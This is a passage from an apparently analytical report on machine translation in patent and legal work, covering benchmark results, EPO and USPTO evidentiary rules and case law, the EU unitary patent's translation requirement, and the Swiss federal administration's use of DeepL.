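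The harm from such a mistake depends on why someone is reading the patent. An examiner checking whether anyone has mixed zinc with resin before can find the answer with either word, but a manufacturer who wants to sell the coating with the pigment could draw exactly the wrong conclusion. *Natural Language Processing in the Patent Domain* (2024) makes a similar point about patents written with the help of a language model, where replacing a word for a feature of the invention with a near-synonym can make the patent worthless.

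### Recent quality tests

The most recent tests cover language models and specialised research systems, not Patent Translate or WIPO Translate. *PatentAgentBench* (2026) tested current models on patent translation between English and Chinese, using agent programs that let the models carry out a task in several steps. With three of these programs (Codex, Claude Code and Hermes), the models scored 62.9 to 69.3 for the accuracy of terms and 64.5 to 79.0 for their consistency. GLM-5.3 scored highest for accuracy and GPT-5.6-Sol for consistency.

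These scores are low for models that write fluent Chinese and English. A term that differs from the expected one can still be correct, so the scores do not mean a third of the terms were wrong. For claims, the consistency scores are more worrying. The choice of agent program also made a difference. GLM-5.3's BLEU score for whole documents was 66.7 with Codex and 55.9 with Hermes, but its scores on a simpler measure of word overlap were nearly the same with both.

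*PatTransBench* (Su and Cheng, 2026) tested PatMT2-7B, a small model trained for patents, on 12,000 pairs of patent texts. It also tested compressed versions, which store the model's numbers less precisely so that it runs faster. The table shows the BLEU scores for the original and one compressed version, fp8.

| Direction | Original | Compressed (fp8) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 40.31 | 40.18 |
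| English to Chinese | 42.96 | 42.70 |
| Chinese to Japanese | 48.65 | 48.69 |
| Japanese to Chinese | 48.38 | 43.95 |
| Chinese to Korean | 36.44 | 36.11 |
| Korean to Chinese | 43.59 | 43.43 |

Compression hardly changed five of the scores but took 4.4 points off the translations from Japanese into Chinese. An office that looked only at the average might not notice. (The scores do not show that the model translates better into Japanese than into Korean, because BLEU depends on how the software divides each language into words.)

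Su and Cheng also asked the model to translate into 38 languages, including many for which it had not been trained on patent translation. It failed in four languages, including Tamil, where it repeated the word for "moreover" 1,949 times. An automatic check that looked only for empty responses passed all 38 languages. No human translators judged the patent translations, so the test does not show how often the model reversed a negation or dropped a condition.

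Two studies from 2025 looked at the translation of patent claims. One of them, *Patent Claim Translation via Continual Pre-training of Large Language Models*, found that a language model with additional training on parallel texts scored higher than conventional neural engines and did better on omissions and repetitions. But it sometimes added content that was not in the source, which the conventional engines did not do. An invented feature in a claim can be as harmful as a missing one, because every feature narrows what the patent covers.

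In *Findings of the First Patent Claims Translation Task at WAT2025*, Nakazawa, Tsunakawa and colleagues (2025) had people mark the errors in claims translated by two teams' systems. They found both ordinary errors and errors specific to patents, but they also found serious faults in the marking. Marking a translated claim requires an understanding of the technology, patent drafting and both languages, and few people have all three.

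Neither the EPO nor WIPO appears to have published a recent count of errors in its own service. The EPO's report that its error rate had halved and WIPO's comparison of its service with rivals both date from the switch to neural translation, and each comes from the office that runs the service.

### When raw output is enough

The use of these translations is better documented than their accuracy. For *Decision-making, Risk, and Gist Machine Translation in the Work of Patent Professionals*, Nurminen (2019) interviewed nine people in Scandinavia between April 2018 and February 2019. Five worked for companies that file patents, two for a service provider and two for a government patent office. They had 17 years' experience on average, and beginners may use the technology less carefully. All nine mentioned the dominance of Chinese patents. China accounted for 1.3 million applications in 2017,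 more than twice as many as the United States.

The interviewees first decided whether a foreign document was relevant, very often from unedited machine translation alone. One estimated that nine out of ten reviews of machine-translated documents ended in rejection. Another called rejecting a document "a pretty strong decision", because the company then stops following the patent. If a translation error has hidden the relevant passage, the company may find out only when the patent's owner objects to its product. A third interviewee said that most mistakes at work came from overlooking a relevant patent, though the sheer number of documents was also to blame.

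If a pending application looked relevant, they usually put it on a list to monitor and did not order a human translation. Its claims would probably change before the office granted a patent, which would make the translation out of date.

They paid for a translator when a mistake could be expensive, usually in infringement disputes and in checks on whether a company could launch a product without infringing someone else's patent. A wrong answer there could lead to a lawsuit and damages. One interviewee said that when their company suspects a competitor of infringing its patent, it searches the prior art with machine translation but has a person translate anything interesting before taking the matter further. The EPO similarly told Slator in 2017 that critical legal and commercial decisions still required human translations.

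Between these extremes, the interviewees had several simple ways to check a doubtful passage. They looked at the drawings and chemical formulas, which need no translation. They ran the text through a second system, often the one on the Chinese or Japanese office's website, and compared the two versions. Differences show the reader which passages to doubt, although two engines can make the same mistake. Some asked a colleague in the country where the patent came from. One relied on the machine for its larger vocabulary and on their own better grasp of the source language's grammar, which works for German but rarely for Korean.

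Nurminen argues that the patent system tolerates errors fairly well. An application usually takes more than two years, the examiner and the applicant exchange several letters, and competitors can oppose the patent afterwards. The EPO's guidelines accept machine translations of prior art, and both sides know when they are using one. In one case, nobody on either side could read Japanese, and the examiner had relied on Google Translate for a Japanese document. The company ran the same document through the EPO's service and replied that the examiner's version contained a mistake.

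These safeguards work best for documents that an examiner cites against an application, because the applicant then has a strong reason to check the translation for mistakes. Nobody has the same reason to recheck a document that the examiner has discarded. If a mistranslation made it seem irrelevant, probably nobody will notice the error unless a competitor later finds the document and uses it to challenge the patent.

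## Machine translations as evidence in patent proceedings

A patent examiner can refuse an application because of a Japanese document that the examiner and the applicant can read only in machine translation. A competitor can use the same document to challenge a granted patent. The EPO and the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) let their examiners rely on machine translations, and an applicant who objects must show what is wrong with the particular translation. Competitors often face stricter rules. In trials before the USPTO's Patent Trial and Appeal Board (PTAB), for example, a party must file an affidavit that its translation is accurate.

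The evidence is always the original document. The law firm D Young & Co points out in *Examination division need certified translation* that a translation only makes the content available in another language. A machine translation error could invalidate a patent over something the earlier document never disclosed.

### When an EPO examiner may rely on one

The EPO's *Guidelines for Examination* cover machine translation in part G, chapter IV. Under the 2025 edition, an examiner may rely on a machine translation of a document in an unfamiliar language other than English, French or German. The examiner must send the translation to the applicant and, if only part of it is relevant, identify the passage. The translation has to convey the meaning of the text, but mistakes in grammar do not disqualify it if the reader can still understand the content. (A new edition took effect on 1 April 2026,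 according to Mondaq.)

An applicant who disputes a machine translation has to produce evidence of how defective it is, such as a better translation of the relevant passage. Arguing that machines are unreliable is not enough, because that objection applies equally to every machine translation and gives the examiner nothing to check.

According to xepc.eu's *GL G IV 4 Documents in a non-official language*, an applicant may dispute the relevance of a foreign document in the search report, giving specific reasons. The examiner must then decide whether the document is still worth pursuing and, if so, obtain a translation of at least the relevant part. If the document remains relevant, the applicant receives a copy of the translation with the next official letter.

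The Guidelines cite two appeal decisions for these rules, and neither supports them very well. In the EPO Boards of Appeal's *T 0991/01* (2003), examiners had refused NEC's application for a device that couples optical components. Four days after announcing the refusal, they faxed NEC a computer translation of the main Japanese document, but did not put a copy in the file. NEC surprised the board by relying on the translation at the appeal hearing. The board admitted it because NEC could reasonably assume that it was on file, but had too little time to analyse a computer-generated text and sent the case back. The translation helped NEC's argument, but the board drew no conclusion from it and did not decide when an examiner may use a machine translation against an applicant.

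The Guidelines cite the Boards' *T 0287/98* (2000) for the point about grammar. A Belgian company had filed an application in Dutch for a way of making fuel from shredded waste. The English version translated *schroot* (scrap metal) as "scrap". The board took "scrap" to mean waste in general and let the company correct the translation. The mistake was in vocabulary, and it changed the meaning of the applicant's own text. The decision doesn't mention machine translation.

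### What the examiner has to supply first

In *T 0655/13* (2018), an EPO appeal board considered a video-coding application from Nippon Telegraph and Telephone and Nagoya University. The examiners had refused it because of an article in a Japanese technical journal. The applicants argued that the article did not disclose the crucial step, switching between two ways of encoding within a single process. The examiners repeated that it did, citing two pages, two figures and the English translation of an earlier official report about the article, but they never supplied a translation of the article itself.

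The board held that the burden of proof initially lies with the examiners. They must provide the translation they used, at least for the relevant sections, because the board cannot review their reasoning without it. This applies even if the applicants read the language, as these did, since otherwise nobody can tell whether the two sides disagree about the technology or about the meaning of a sentence. The board sent the case back and ordered the EPO to refund the appeal fee.

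The applicant therefore has the burden of showing a translation error only after the examiner has supplied a translation and pointed to a passage.

### One sentence about surfactant

A single garbled sentence decided the outcome of the EPO Boards of Appeal's *T 1343/12* (2014). Two Japanese companies, Uni-Charm and Sanyo Chemical, wanted to patent an oil that helps cleaning cloths pick up dust and makes allergens harmless. The EPO found three Japanese documents in its search and asked the companies for translations in its search opinion. According to IPKat's *Patents In, Garbage Out?* (2014), they supplied machine translations, as they were entitled to do.

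In December 2011 the examiners refused the application for lack of inventive step, meaning that a skilled person would have found the invention obvious from earlier documents. One of these, D1, described a similar dust-collecting oil, and another, D4, described plant extracts that inactivate allergens.

The companies appealed and, at the hearing in October 2014, submitted new claims limited to oils with 10 to 30% by mass of certain surfactants, which help the anti-allergen ingredient mix with the oil. The oils in D1's examples appeared to contain only 2% surfactant. The board was convinced that adding D4's plant extract to D1's oil was an obvious option, so it still had to decide whether raising the amount of surfactant was obvious.

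The machine translation of D1 contained a sentence about the surfactant "used besides the above of below 10 mass %". It went on to give a range of 0.1 to 8%, followed by "still more preferably preferably". The board found two possible readings:

- The total had to stay below 10%, and 0.1 to 8% was the preferred range. D1 would then lead a skilled person away from the claimed oil.
- The oil could contain up to 10% of one surfactant and a further 0.1 to 8% of another. The total could then approach 18%, well inside the claimed range, and D1 would point towards the invention.

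The companies argued that another paragraph and the examples in D1 favoured amounts far below 10%. The board replied that the translation of that paragraph was also too poor to settle the matter. Almost three years after the refusal, the board set it aside and told the examiners to reconsider inventive step using a certified translation, one whose translator vouches for its accuracy.

The board did not say who had to obtain or pay for the certified translation. IPKat presumed that the examiners would have to obtain it at the EPO's expense, because whoever alleges that a document defeats a claim should make the complete case. It noted that in an older appeal, T 243/96, the board had supplied the applicant with a full translation. IPKat conceded that two Japanese companies could have cleared up the ambiguity earlier and fairly cheaply, though they had no duty to help the office refuse their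 application. A human translator might also have found the Japanese sentence ambiguous.

### Second attempts in opposition cases

In an opposition, a competitor asks the EPO to revoke a patent after grant. The opponent has to substantiate its objections, and according to xepc.eu's *CLR III G 5.1.1 General*, the patent owner gets the benefit of the doubt if the EPO cannot establish the facts.

The boards have treated replacement translations differently depending on who files them and why. Just Patent Law's *T 1332/12* (2017) reports a case in which the opponent had filed a Japanese patent application with a machine translation from the Japan Patent Office. The patent owner lost at first, then filed a newer machine translation from the same office on appeal. The board accepted it, finding nothing in the European Patent Convention to stop a party from correcting a translation, even one the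 other side had filed. The differences were minor and clarified the wording without changing the technical content.

The opponent in *T 2187/14* (2018), a case about casting metal ingots from two alloys, was less successful. The board called its machine translation of a Japanese document "barely understandable" and did not intend to consider it. When the opponent filed a second machine translation, the board refused to let a party keep filing them until one had the nuance that party needed. It held that the opponent should have filed a certified translation at the earliest opportunity.

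The board used both versions only to help it understand the drawings. These showed cooling rollers pressing a sheet of solid alloy onto another alloy with a molten core, whereas the patent required contact with a surface that was only partly solid. The opponent lost. Just Patent Law's *T 0350/12* (2015) reports that another board had earlier used a poor computer translation in the same way, only to interpret the figures and the abstract.

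Just Patent Law (2018) questioned the legal basis for considering a document only as an aid to understanding its figures. It said the board should perhaps have admitted the first translation, but agreed that neither the board nor the other party should have to guess what the Japanese document meant. Online commenters on the decision pointed out that the EPO could have asked for a better translation but never did, and that two translations are hardly "numerous". Others replied that a party relying on a document takes the risk that nobody can understand it.

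The critics' objection to the procedure is reasonable, because the board could have asked for a certified translation when it warned the opponent five months before the hearing. Still, it makes sense to demand more from this opponent than from the patent owner in T 1332/12, who was only clarifying a document the other side had introduced.

### Examination in the United States

In the memo *Machine Translation of a Non-English Document Being Relied Upon by the Examiner*, Hirshfeld (2009), then the USPTO's acting head of examination policy, told examiners that they should typically use machine translations instead of human ones. The memo mainly concerned appeals, where an examiner has to supply a translation of any foreign-language document used to support a refusal. A machine translation meets that requirement, and an applicant who challenges it has to show that it is inaccurate.

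However, the applicant may not have to pay for a certified translation. If the applicant supplies an uncertified one, or other evidence of material errors, the examiner may order a human translation from the office's own information centre. The examiner may also order one on their own initiative if they suspect material errors or if no machine translation is available. The USPTO's examination manual, as quoted in BlueIron IP's *Can examiners rely on machine translations of foreign language documents*, permits examiners to rely on a machine translation unless its quality is too poor to be adequate evidence of the document's contents.

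A federal appeals court accepted a very poor translation in a dispute over aquarium lights. The examiner had rejected Orbital Technologies' patents because of a Japanese document about cooling an aquarium lamp with a fan. The machine translation was often ungrammatical, had placeholders for words that could not be translated, and opened with a disclaimer about its accuracy. The examiner also forgot to give Orbital a copy until after Orbital had appealed. The court held that Orbital had given up its right to complain about the delay by not accepting an offer to reopen the examination.

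Judge Clevenger (2015) wrote in *In re Orbital Technologies* that the translation was adequate because the technology was simple and the drawings were clear enough, "without blessing the use of machine translations in all cases". At the hearing, the USPTO itself agreed that a translation of this quality might be inadequate in other cases. Drawings would have helped much less with the surfactant, because a drawing of a cleaning cloth cannot show whether an oil contains 8% or 18%.

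### The affidavit rule in PTAB trials

A company that wants to cancel a competitor's US patent can petition the PTAB for an inter partes review, a trial on whether earlier documents make the patent invalid. Under 37 CFR 42.63(b), reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Form of evidence*, a party that relies on a foreign-language document must file an English translation and "an affidavit attesting to the accuracy of the translation". The rule doesn't exclude machine translation, but someone has to attest to its accuracy and can only do so responsibly after comparing it with the original.

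Shenzhen Aurora Technology did not follow this rule in 2020 when it challenged a patent owned by Putco. All its arguments relied on a Taiwanese patent, and one also relied on a Japanese publication. Blackman, a patent attorney, recounts that the company filed machine translations of both without affidavits. The Taiwanese translation was also incomplete, and the Japanese one carried a note that a machine translation service had produced it. The PTAB found significant questions about the translations' accuracy and refused to open a trial, without requiring Putco to identify any mistranslation.

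Filing the affidavit later may not help. In an earlier case, described in PTAB Trial Blog's *Denying Rehearing IPR2014-01121, 01122, 01123*, the petitioner supplied affidavits after the petition. The PTAB held that accepting them would require giving the petition a new filing date, which would fall after the one-year limit for a challenge. But the National Law Review reports that in another case the PTAB accepted verified translations late and advised lawyers not to fight over technical defects that harm nobody. The PTAB has also required an affidavit for a translation that was already in the USPTO's file, according to a National Law Review note on *Normal International*.

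The same machine translation can be good enough for an examiner to refuse an application but not for a competitor to start a trial. This difference is defensible because an applicant can still argue with the examiner and amend the claims, while a patent owner in a trial may lose a right that investors and licensees already rely on. The challenger has also chosen the document and had time to find a translator.

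### The Unified Patent Court

The Unified Patent Court, which hears disputes over European patents for a group of EU countries, does not appear to have ruled on machine translations of earlier documents. Its Court of Appeal dealt with a related problem on 5 November 2025 in *Seoul Viosys v expert*, reported in EPLAW's *UPC* (2025). The parties disputed whether a patent contained matter missing from an earlier application, including where the original application was not in an official EPO language. The court held that it could decide for itself what a skilled person would understand from the earlier application as a whole.

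Small differences in wording can matter a great deal when the translated text is the patent owner's own. Mathys & Squire (2025) describe an EPO opposition in which the parties argued over whether a Chinese application placed an air channel "in the centre on" or "in the centre of" one end of a cigarette holder. The case ended before the EPO decided.

### Who should pay for a better translation

Requiring the objector to prove an error makes examination faster and gives examiners access to far more documents. If a general complaint were enough, any applicant facing a foreign-language citation could make the office pay for a human translation, even where the machine version was clear. IPKat observed that either the EPO or an applicant could afford one translation, but that the cost to the office would add up over all the foreign documents it cites. The applicant usually knows the technology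 better than the examiner and can often see which sentence matters. Japanese applicants facing a Japanese document can also check that sentence themselves.

A small European company facing the same document is in a much weaker position. It has to pay a translator before it knows whether the machine translation contains a mistake, and if there is none, it gets nothing for the money. If it can't afford a translator, it may give up part of its invention because of an error nobody has noticed. The office chose the document and is using it to deny the company a right, so there is a good argument that the office should pay to make it intelligible.

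Better machine translation may make this problem worse. Most of the disputed translations date from before the patent offices adopted neural systems, and they contained faults obvious enough to make readers suspicious, such as "still more preferably preferably". A neural system might have turned the surfactant sentence into fluent English with only one of the two meanings, and neither the board nor the companies' European attorney would have had a reason to ask for a certified translation.

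The burden on the applicant is fair only if it is light. A second machine translation costs almost nothing, and if it disagrees with the first on the crucial passage, the office should have to pay for a human translation of that passage. Hirshfeld's memo comes close to this by letting examiners order a human translation when an applicant supplies "other evidence" of material errors, but it leaves the decision to the examiner. Comparing two machine translations would not catch an error that both systems make, so an examiner who is about to refuse an application because of one sentence should have a person check the translation of that sentence, even if nobody has complained.

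## The unitary patent: a law that waits for better machine translation

The unitary patent is a single patent that is valid in 18 EU countries. Its owner currently has to supply one translation of it, but this requirement will end when machine translation is good enough, or on 1 June 2035 at the latest. A committee will first evaluate the EPO's machine translations in 2029, and a good result could end the requirement before 2035.

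### Why it took until 2023

A conventional European patent becomes a bundle of national patents once the EPO grants it. In some countries the owner then has to take further steps, such as filing a translation, and each country charges its own renewal fees. For a unitary patent, the owner makes one request to the EPO and pays one annual fee. The EPO's *Operation of the Unitary Patent system* (2025) puts the cost up to year 10 at €7,388, compared with €10,767 for a conventional patent in four countries. Official fees account for only €261 of the difference. The rest is external costs, presumably mostly fees for translators and patent attorneys.

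European governments had been trying to create a unitary patent since the 1970s. A convention from that decade never took effect because too few states ratified it, and the Commission made new proposals in 2000 and 2010. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court of Justice (Grand Chamber) of 5 May 2015* (2015) records the argument of the governments defending the final scheme that disagreements over language had frustrated every earlier attempt. Managing IP's *CJEU Advocate General* reported that Spain and Italy objected to having English, French and German as the official languages. The other 25 member states went ahead under enhanced cooperation, a procedure that lets a group of EU countries adopt rules for themselves. Spain and Italy also challenged the use of that procedure, and lost in the same court's *Spain v European Council* (2013).

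Twenty-five EU countries take part in the unitary patent legislation, including Italy, which joined in 2015. Spain and Croatia remain outside. A unitary patent covers only the 18 participating countries that have also ratified the agreement on the Unified Patent Court. The system and the court both opened on 1 June 2023. Barker Brettell's *Three years of the Unitary Patent and Unified Patent Court* (2026) counts more than 103,000 requests for unitary patents in the first three years.

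### One translation after grant

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) No 1260/2012* (2012) sets the translation rules, which build on the way the EPO already publishes patents. The office handles each application in one of its three languages and publishes the granted patent in that language, with translations of the claims into the other two. Under Article 3, the owner of a unitary patent does not have to provide any further translation. A Finnish company interested in a patent granted in German would find the claims in three languages but the description only in German.

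Article 6 postpones this arrangement. During a transitional period, the owner must file one full translation with the request. If the EPO granted the patent in French or German, the translation must be into English. If it granted the patent in English, the owner may choose any other official EU language. Anyone who reads English can therefore read every unitary patent in full, while speakers of other languages depend on the owner's choice. Nothing in the Regulation encourages owners to choose less widely used languages such as Latvian or Maltese, and an owner who also wants protection in Spain needs a Spanish translation anyway and can presumably file the same one.

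The EPO publishes the translation for information only, without legal effect. According to recital 12, owners should not use "automated means" to produce these translations, which are meant to be good enough to help train the EPO's translation engines. But a recital explains a law's purpose and does not impose a duty by itself, and Article 6 requires only a "full translation".

The EPO does not enforce the recital. Its guidance, *Do I need to file a translation of the European patent*, repeats the wording about automated means, but says that the translation needs no certification and that the office does not check its accuracy. The office checks only whether the owner has filed a translation, and allows another month if not. *A guide to the UPC and the UP*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, concludes that the EPO considers the output of its own Patent Translate service sufficient. The EPO's guidance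 does not say this, and the guide adds that the Court of Justice would make the final decision. Kluwer Patent Blog's *A new European patent landscape* (2023) notes doubts about how useful and reliable unchecked translations will be.

The lack of checks also weakens the plan to use the translations for training. If owners file raw machine output, the EPO's engine may be trained on its own mistakes, as eTranslation can be through Euramis. There are also few translations for each language. An even split of 103,000 translations across 24 languages would give each about 4,300, far fewer than the EPO once required for a new language, though these would add to the translations it already has.

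A separate scheme pays €500 towards translation costs for applicants who file in an EU language other than the EPO's three. It is open to small firms, individuals, non-profit organisations, universities and public research bodies in the EU. The EPO had granted 1,924 of 2,255 claims for the payment by the end of June 2025.

### When the duty ends

The transitional period began when the Regulation started to apply, on 1 June 2023. The later dates follow from Article 6.

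| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2029 | First evaluation of the machine translations, after six years |
| 1 June 2031 | Second evaluation |
| 1 June 2033 | Third evaluation |
| 1 June 2035 | The period lapses after twelve years, unless the EU has ended it earlier |

After each evaluation by the committee of experts, the Commission reports to the Council and may propose ending the period early. The committee itself does not decide when the period ends. The Regulation sets the period at twelve years and allows the EU to shorten it, although Bird & Bird call it "initially six years". If the committee finds in 2033 that translations into Estonian are unreliable, the owner's duty will still end in 2035 unless the EU amends the Regulation.

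The Council of the European Union reasoned in 2012 that, given the state of the technology, developing high-quality machine translation could not take more than twelve years. This was optimistic at the time. In Kluwer Patent Blog's *Translating the Unitary Patent II* (2014), officials from the Hungarian, Finnish and Czech patent offices called the EPO's machine translations "rather bad" and possibly "useless". Jorma Hanski of the Finnish office doubted that statistical engines would work for Finnish. The EPO has since moved to neural translation. Because the court opened so late, developers will have had more than 22 years by June 2035.

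### What an accused firm can demand

Suppose a small Portuguese company sells window fittings in Portugal and Finland, and a German competitor accuses it of infringing a unitary patent granted in German. The file contains an English translation, but nobody at the company reads German or technical English.

Article 4 entitles the company to a full translation. It can choose Portuguese, because it is based in Portugal, or Finnish or Swedish, the official languages of Finland, where some of the alleged infringement took place. A Spanish company accused of infringement in Portugal could ask for Spanish, even though Spain is outside the system, because the company's home country only has to be an EU member. The court can also demand a translation into the language of its proceedings. The patent owner pays for both translations, and under recital 8 neither should be a machine translation.

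The German text still determines what the patent covers. If it claims a fitting with a spring but the Portuguese translation says "steel spring", a company that uses plastic springs may think it isn't infringing and carry on.

The translation matters most for damages. Suppose the company sold 10,000 fittings before it received the translation and 2,000 afterwards. For the first 10,000, the court must consider whether the company knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that it was infringing. For the other 2,000, the company could hardly claim not to have known. Article 4 singles out small firms, individuals, non-profit organisations, universities and public research bodies for this assessment. Recital 9 adds other circumstances, including whether a small firm operates only locally, the language in which the EPO handled the patent and, for now, the translation filed with the request.

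This protects the company less than an exemption would. The Regulation doesn't specify how much a court should reduce the damages, and the court can still order the company to stop selling, because the provision concerns only damages.

Better machine translation could further weaken a company's defence that it did not know it was infringing a patent. Recital 11 says that machine translations of patents should have no legal effect, but what a company had reasonable grounds to know depends on the facts. Once a free service offers a readable Portuguese version of every patent, an owner can argue that the company should have read it. A company that relied on a mistranslation could argue strongly that it acted in good faith. The Regulation leaves both questions to the courts.

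### Spain's case against the Regulation

In March 2013, Spain asked the Court of Justice to annul the Regulation (case C-147/13). Two of its five arguments involved machine translation. Spain argued that the language rules discriminated against people who could not read the EPO's languages and would not get even the patent claims in their own language. In its view, neither machine translation nor a translation supplied during a dispute made up for this. Spain also argued that the rules breached legal certainty, because the promised machine translation system did not exist when the Council adopted them and nobody could guarantee that it would work in a field where accuracy was so important.

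The Council replied that the absence of a Spanish version would have little effect. It said that patent attorneys, who handle most patents, know other languages, and that only a small proportion of European applications were translated into Spanish. It also pointed to the planned machine translation system and to Article 4's protection for small firms. Ten governments, the European Parliament and the Commission supported the Council.

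The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected all five arguments in May 2015. It held that EU law contains no general principle that everything affecting a citizen's interests must be in that citizen's language. The EU may treat its languages differently if it has a legitimate aim and goes no further than necessary. Making patents cheaper and easier to obtain was such an aim. The court found that the compensation scheme, the transitional translations and the rules for disputes kept a fair balance between patent owners and other businesses.

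On the reliability of machine translation, the court accepted Spain's premise. There was no guarantee that the system would work properly, but this was not a reason to annul the Regulation, "since no such guarantee could be given". Nor did it create legal uncertainty that a translation supplied in a dispute had no legal force, because everyone could know which language version was authentic. (The authentic version of this judgment is the Spanish one, since Spanish was the language of the case.)

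The court's answer is convincing on legal certainty in the narrow sense, since a company can know which text is binding even if it can't read it. It is less convincing on Spain's practical complaint. The court counted the transitional translations among the safeguards for people who don't read the EPO's languages, but that safeguard ends by 2035 even if machine translations are still poor. After that, a company accused of infringement can still demand a human translation, but one that wants to check a patent before launching a product will have to rely on machine translation or pay a translator itself.

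### What "high quality" could mean

The Regulation requires an "objective evaluation" of whether high-quality machine translations of patents and applications are available in all the official EU languages, but it sets no score, test or maximum number of errors. Because the requirement covers every official language, a good average should not be enough if translations into one language are poor. The evaluation also has to cover translation out of English, French and German, whereas the EPO's own examiners mainly need translations into English.

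The EPO already regards the approach as a success. In its 2025 report, it says that the translation arrangements have kept up with technology, that the engines cover all the official EU languages and that businesses, patent offices and the public use them heavily every day. It concludes that this should largely allay earlier fears. The committee has to assess coverage, among other things, but heavy use is poor evidence of accuracy, because people will use even a mediocre translation when it is free and they have no other.

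An automatic score such as BLEU would be objective but too crude for patent claims. A better test would check whether the translations serve their purpose, which is to tell people what a patent contains. The committee could give Latvian engineers descriptions of several products and some machine-translated claims, and ask which products the patent covers. Patent attorneys working from the original would answer the same questions. The most important result would be how often the engineers wrongly concluded that a product was safe to sell. Repeating this for every language would be expensive, though the committee could use a small sample of patents for each.

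The committee's membership is another difficulty. Under the Regulation, the committee is independent, but its members represent the EPO, which develops the translations, and organisations of patent users that attend the EPO's governing council as observers. Many of these users would save money if the translation duty ended, though they also need to read other companies' patents. Small firms that never apply for a patent have no seat of their own.

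Little preparation for the first review is visible so far. The EPO promises to support the committee "in due time" and refers to an annex of its working arrangement with the Commission. Neither institution appears to have named the committee's members or set a pass mark. The Commission is also preparing a general report on the unitary patent, separate from the evaluation of machine translation. That report was due by June 2026, and the European Patent Office's *Select Committee commends strong Unitary Patent uptake and SME engagement* (2026) described it as "well underway" in March. If preparation for the review started early, the EPO could set aside some newly filed translations as test material, have people verify them, and keep them out of the engines' training data until 2029.

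## Switzerland: federal translators and a test on Swiss law

All staff of the Swiss federal administration can use DeepL Pro, and they now run more than a million pages a month through it. They are allowed to use it for reading and informal messages, but anything official goes to professional translators, who decide how much machine output to use. In SwiLTra-Bench, a large test of machine translation on Swiss law, the best system depended on the type of text and on who marked the translations.

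### One law in three languages

A Swiss federal law is equally binding in German, French and Italian. As in the EU, officials usually draft in one language, and the translations also become authentic texts. Swiss officials draft mostly in German. Romansh, the fourth national language, has fewer than 50,000 speakers. The government translates only some laws into Romansh and English, and these versions have no legal force.

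The Federal Supreme Court issues each judgment in one language, normally that of the decision under appeal. For its leading cases it also publishes headnotes, short summaries of the legal points, in German, French and Italian. A lawyer in Italian-speaking Ticino may find a case through its Italian headnote and then have to read the judgment in German.

### The trial of 2019

The administration bought 130 licences for DeepL Pro in March 2019 and invited 145 translators to try it on texts from their own work. The *Bericht DeepL-Test* (2019) by the administration's working group on machine translation, the Arbeitsgruppe "Maschinelle Übersetzung", reports that 84 took part. They judged 84% of the outputs at least roughly understandable, but fewer than half suitable for producing a translation. After a test translation, 49% thought they would have been faster without the machine, 36% thought the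 opposite and the rest couldn't say. Nobody timed them, and the Commission's timing study found that some translators misjudge their own speed.

Many of the errors involved terms from the wrong country. DeepL translated the French name of the Swiss federal audit office as *Bundesrechnungshof*, which is Germany's audit office, and added the abbreviation of the Swiss customs administration. It replaced the abbreviation of a Swiss data protection ordinance with that of the German data protection act, and turned a surplus of 2.9 billion into 2.9 billion euros. In one Italian translation, an appeal that the Federal Criminal Court had dismissed became a *denuncia*, a report of a crime. All of these errors read smoothly, and a reader without the original could have missed most of them.

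The working group recommended giving everyone DeepL Pro, but letting staff who are not translators use it only for their own understanding. They were to send the language services (the administration's translation departments) anything they wanted to publish or pass on. Nobody was to enter personal data or documents classified as internal, confidential or secret. This excludes much legal work, because most files about a particular person contain personal data. The group also suggested testing engines that the administration could train on its own texts and run locally.

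### A million pages a month

The most recent account is *Künstliche Intelligenz* (Benli-Trichet, Kübler and Stojanović, 2026), a pilot study for the federal delegate for multilingualism. It cites an unpublished staff survey from 2024 in which 99% of respondents used machine translation, 47% of them daily, and 95% were satisfied with DeepL Pro. Keen users may have been more likely to answer. Under a 2024 leaflet, staff may use DeepL Pro only for informal communication without sensitive or personal data.

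The current contract cost 1,908,000 francs for two years and can run until 2033. At a million pages a month, that is about 8 centimes a page:

1,908,000 ÷ 24,000,000 ≈ 0.08 francs

The in-house translators produced just over 294,000 pages in 2024, while staff put about 41 times as many through DeepL. Most of the raw DeepL output probably stays in emails and working papers. Professional translators still handle external texts.

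Benli-Trichet and colleagues report no significant change in the size of the language services or the volume they translate. By their own figures, however, full-time posts rose 9% between 2019 and 2024, from 325 to 354, while pages translated in-house rose 25%, from 235,000. Output per post therefore rose about 15%, from 723 pages to 831. Machine translation may explain some of this increase, but the administration was also introducing a common translation memory program in those years, and a page of a newsletter counts the same as a page of a statute.

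The researchers also held two discussions with about 20 federal employees each in October 2025. Participants said that French and Italian speakers now write in their own languages more often, because German-speaking colleagues can translate the messages. But they found translations into Italian uneven and those into Romansh very unreliable. Checking doubtful passages tends to fall to the team members with the best language skills, who often belong to a linguistic minority, and this extra work is rarely included in job descriptions.

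### What the translators said in 2023

*Translators' perspectives on machine translation uses and impacts in the Swiss Confederation* (Canavese and Cadwell, 2024) surveyed the language services from November 2023. The survey received 217 complete replies from a workforce of 481, a response rate of 45%. Most respondents were in-house translators, but heads of service, terminologists, legal drafters and trainees also took part.

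Half the translators used machine translation every day and another 22% a few times a week, while 16% used it at most a few times a year. They most often saw its suggestions in their translation program when the translation memory had no match. They tended to use it for whole texts only when a job was urgent and unimportant. Some ran it after translating a text themselves, to check that they had left nothing out. This is a sensible use in legal work, because the translator interprets the source before seeing the machine's version.

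An open question about how machine translation affected the translators' work drew 193 answers. Many respondents said it made them faster on simple texts, and one Italian translator said it had lifted the quality of their writing to "a new dimension". Negative comments were more frequent and more detailed. Respondents feared mistakes that read fluently, poorer language, tighter deadlines and job losses, and one did not intend to "fraternise with the foe". The researchers deliberately did not report how often each view occurred, so the answers show the range of opinion but not the share of translators who held each view.

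Translators complained that officials outside the language services increasingly translated texts themselves, against the guidelines, and then asked for proofreading, sometimes without supplying the original. A translator who receives only the French output can correct the French, but can't see that a condition from the German is missing. The rule that professionals handle official texts offers little protection if translators see the texts only at this stage.

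The administration had introduced machine translation fairly carefully. Translators took part in the 2019 trial, and in November 2020 the Federal Chancellery set up a centre of expertise to train them and evaluate new tools. Most translators could choose whether to use machine translation. The Chancellery signed a new contract with DeepL in December 2023 after a call for tenders. Canavese and Cadwell approve of the training and of involving translators. They are more concerned about the deadlines and expectations of the officials who order translations, which training translators does not change.

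The survey describes the situation at the end of 2023. The 2024 staff survey and the 2026 pilot study are more recent, but they cover federal employees in general and don't show whether the translators have changed their minds.

### What SwiLTra-Bench contains

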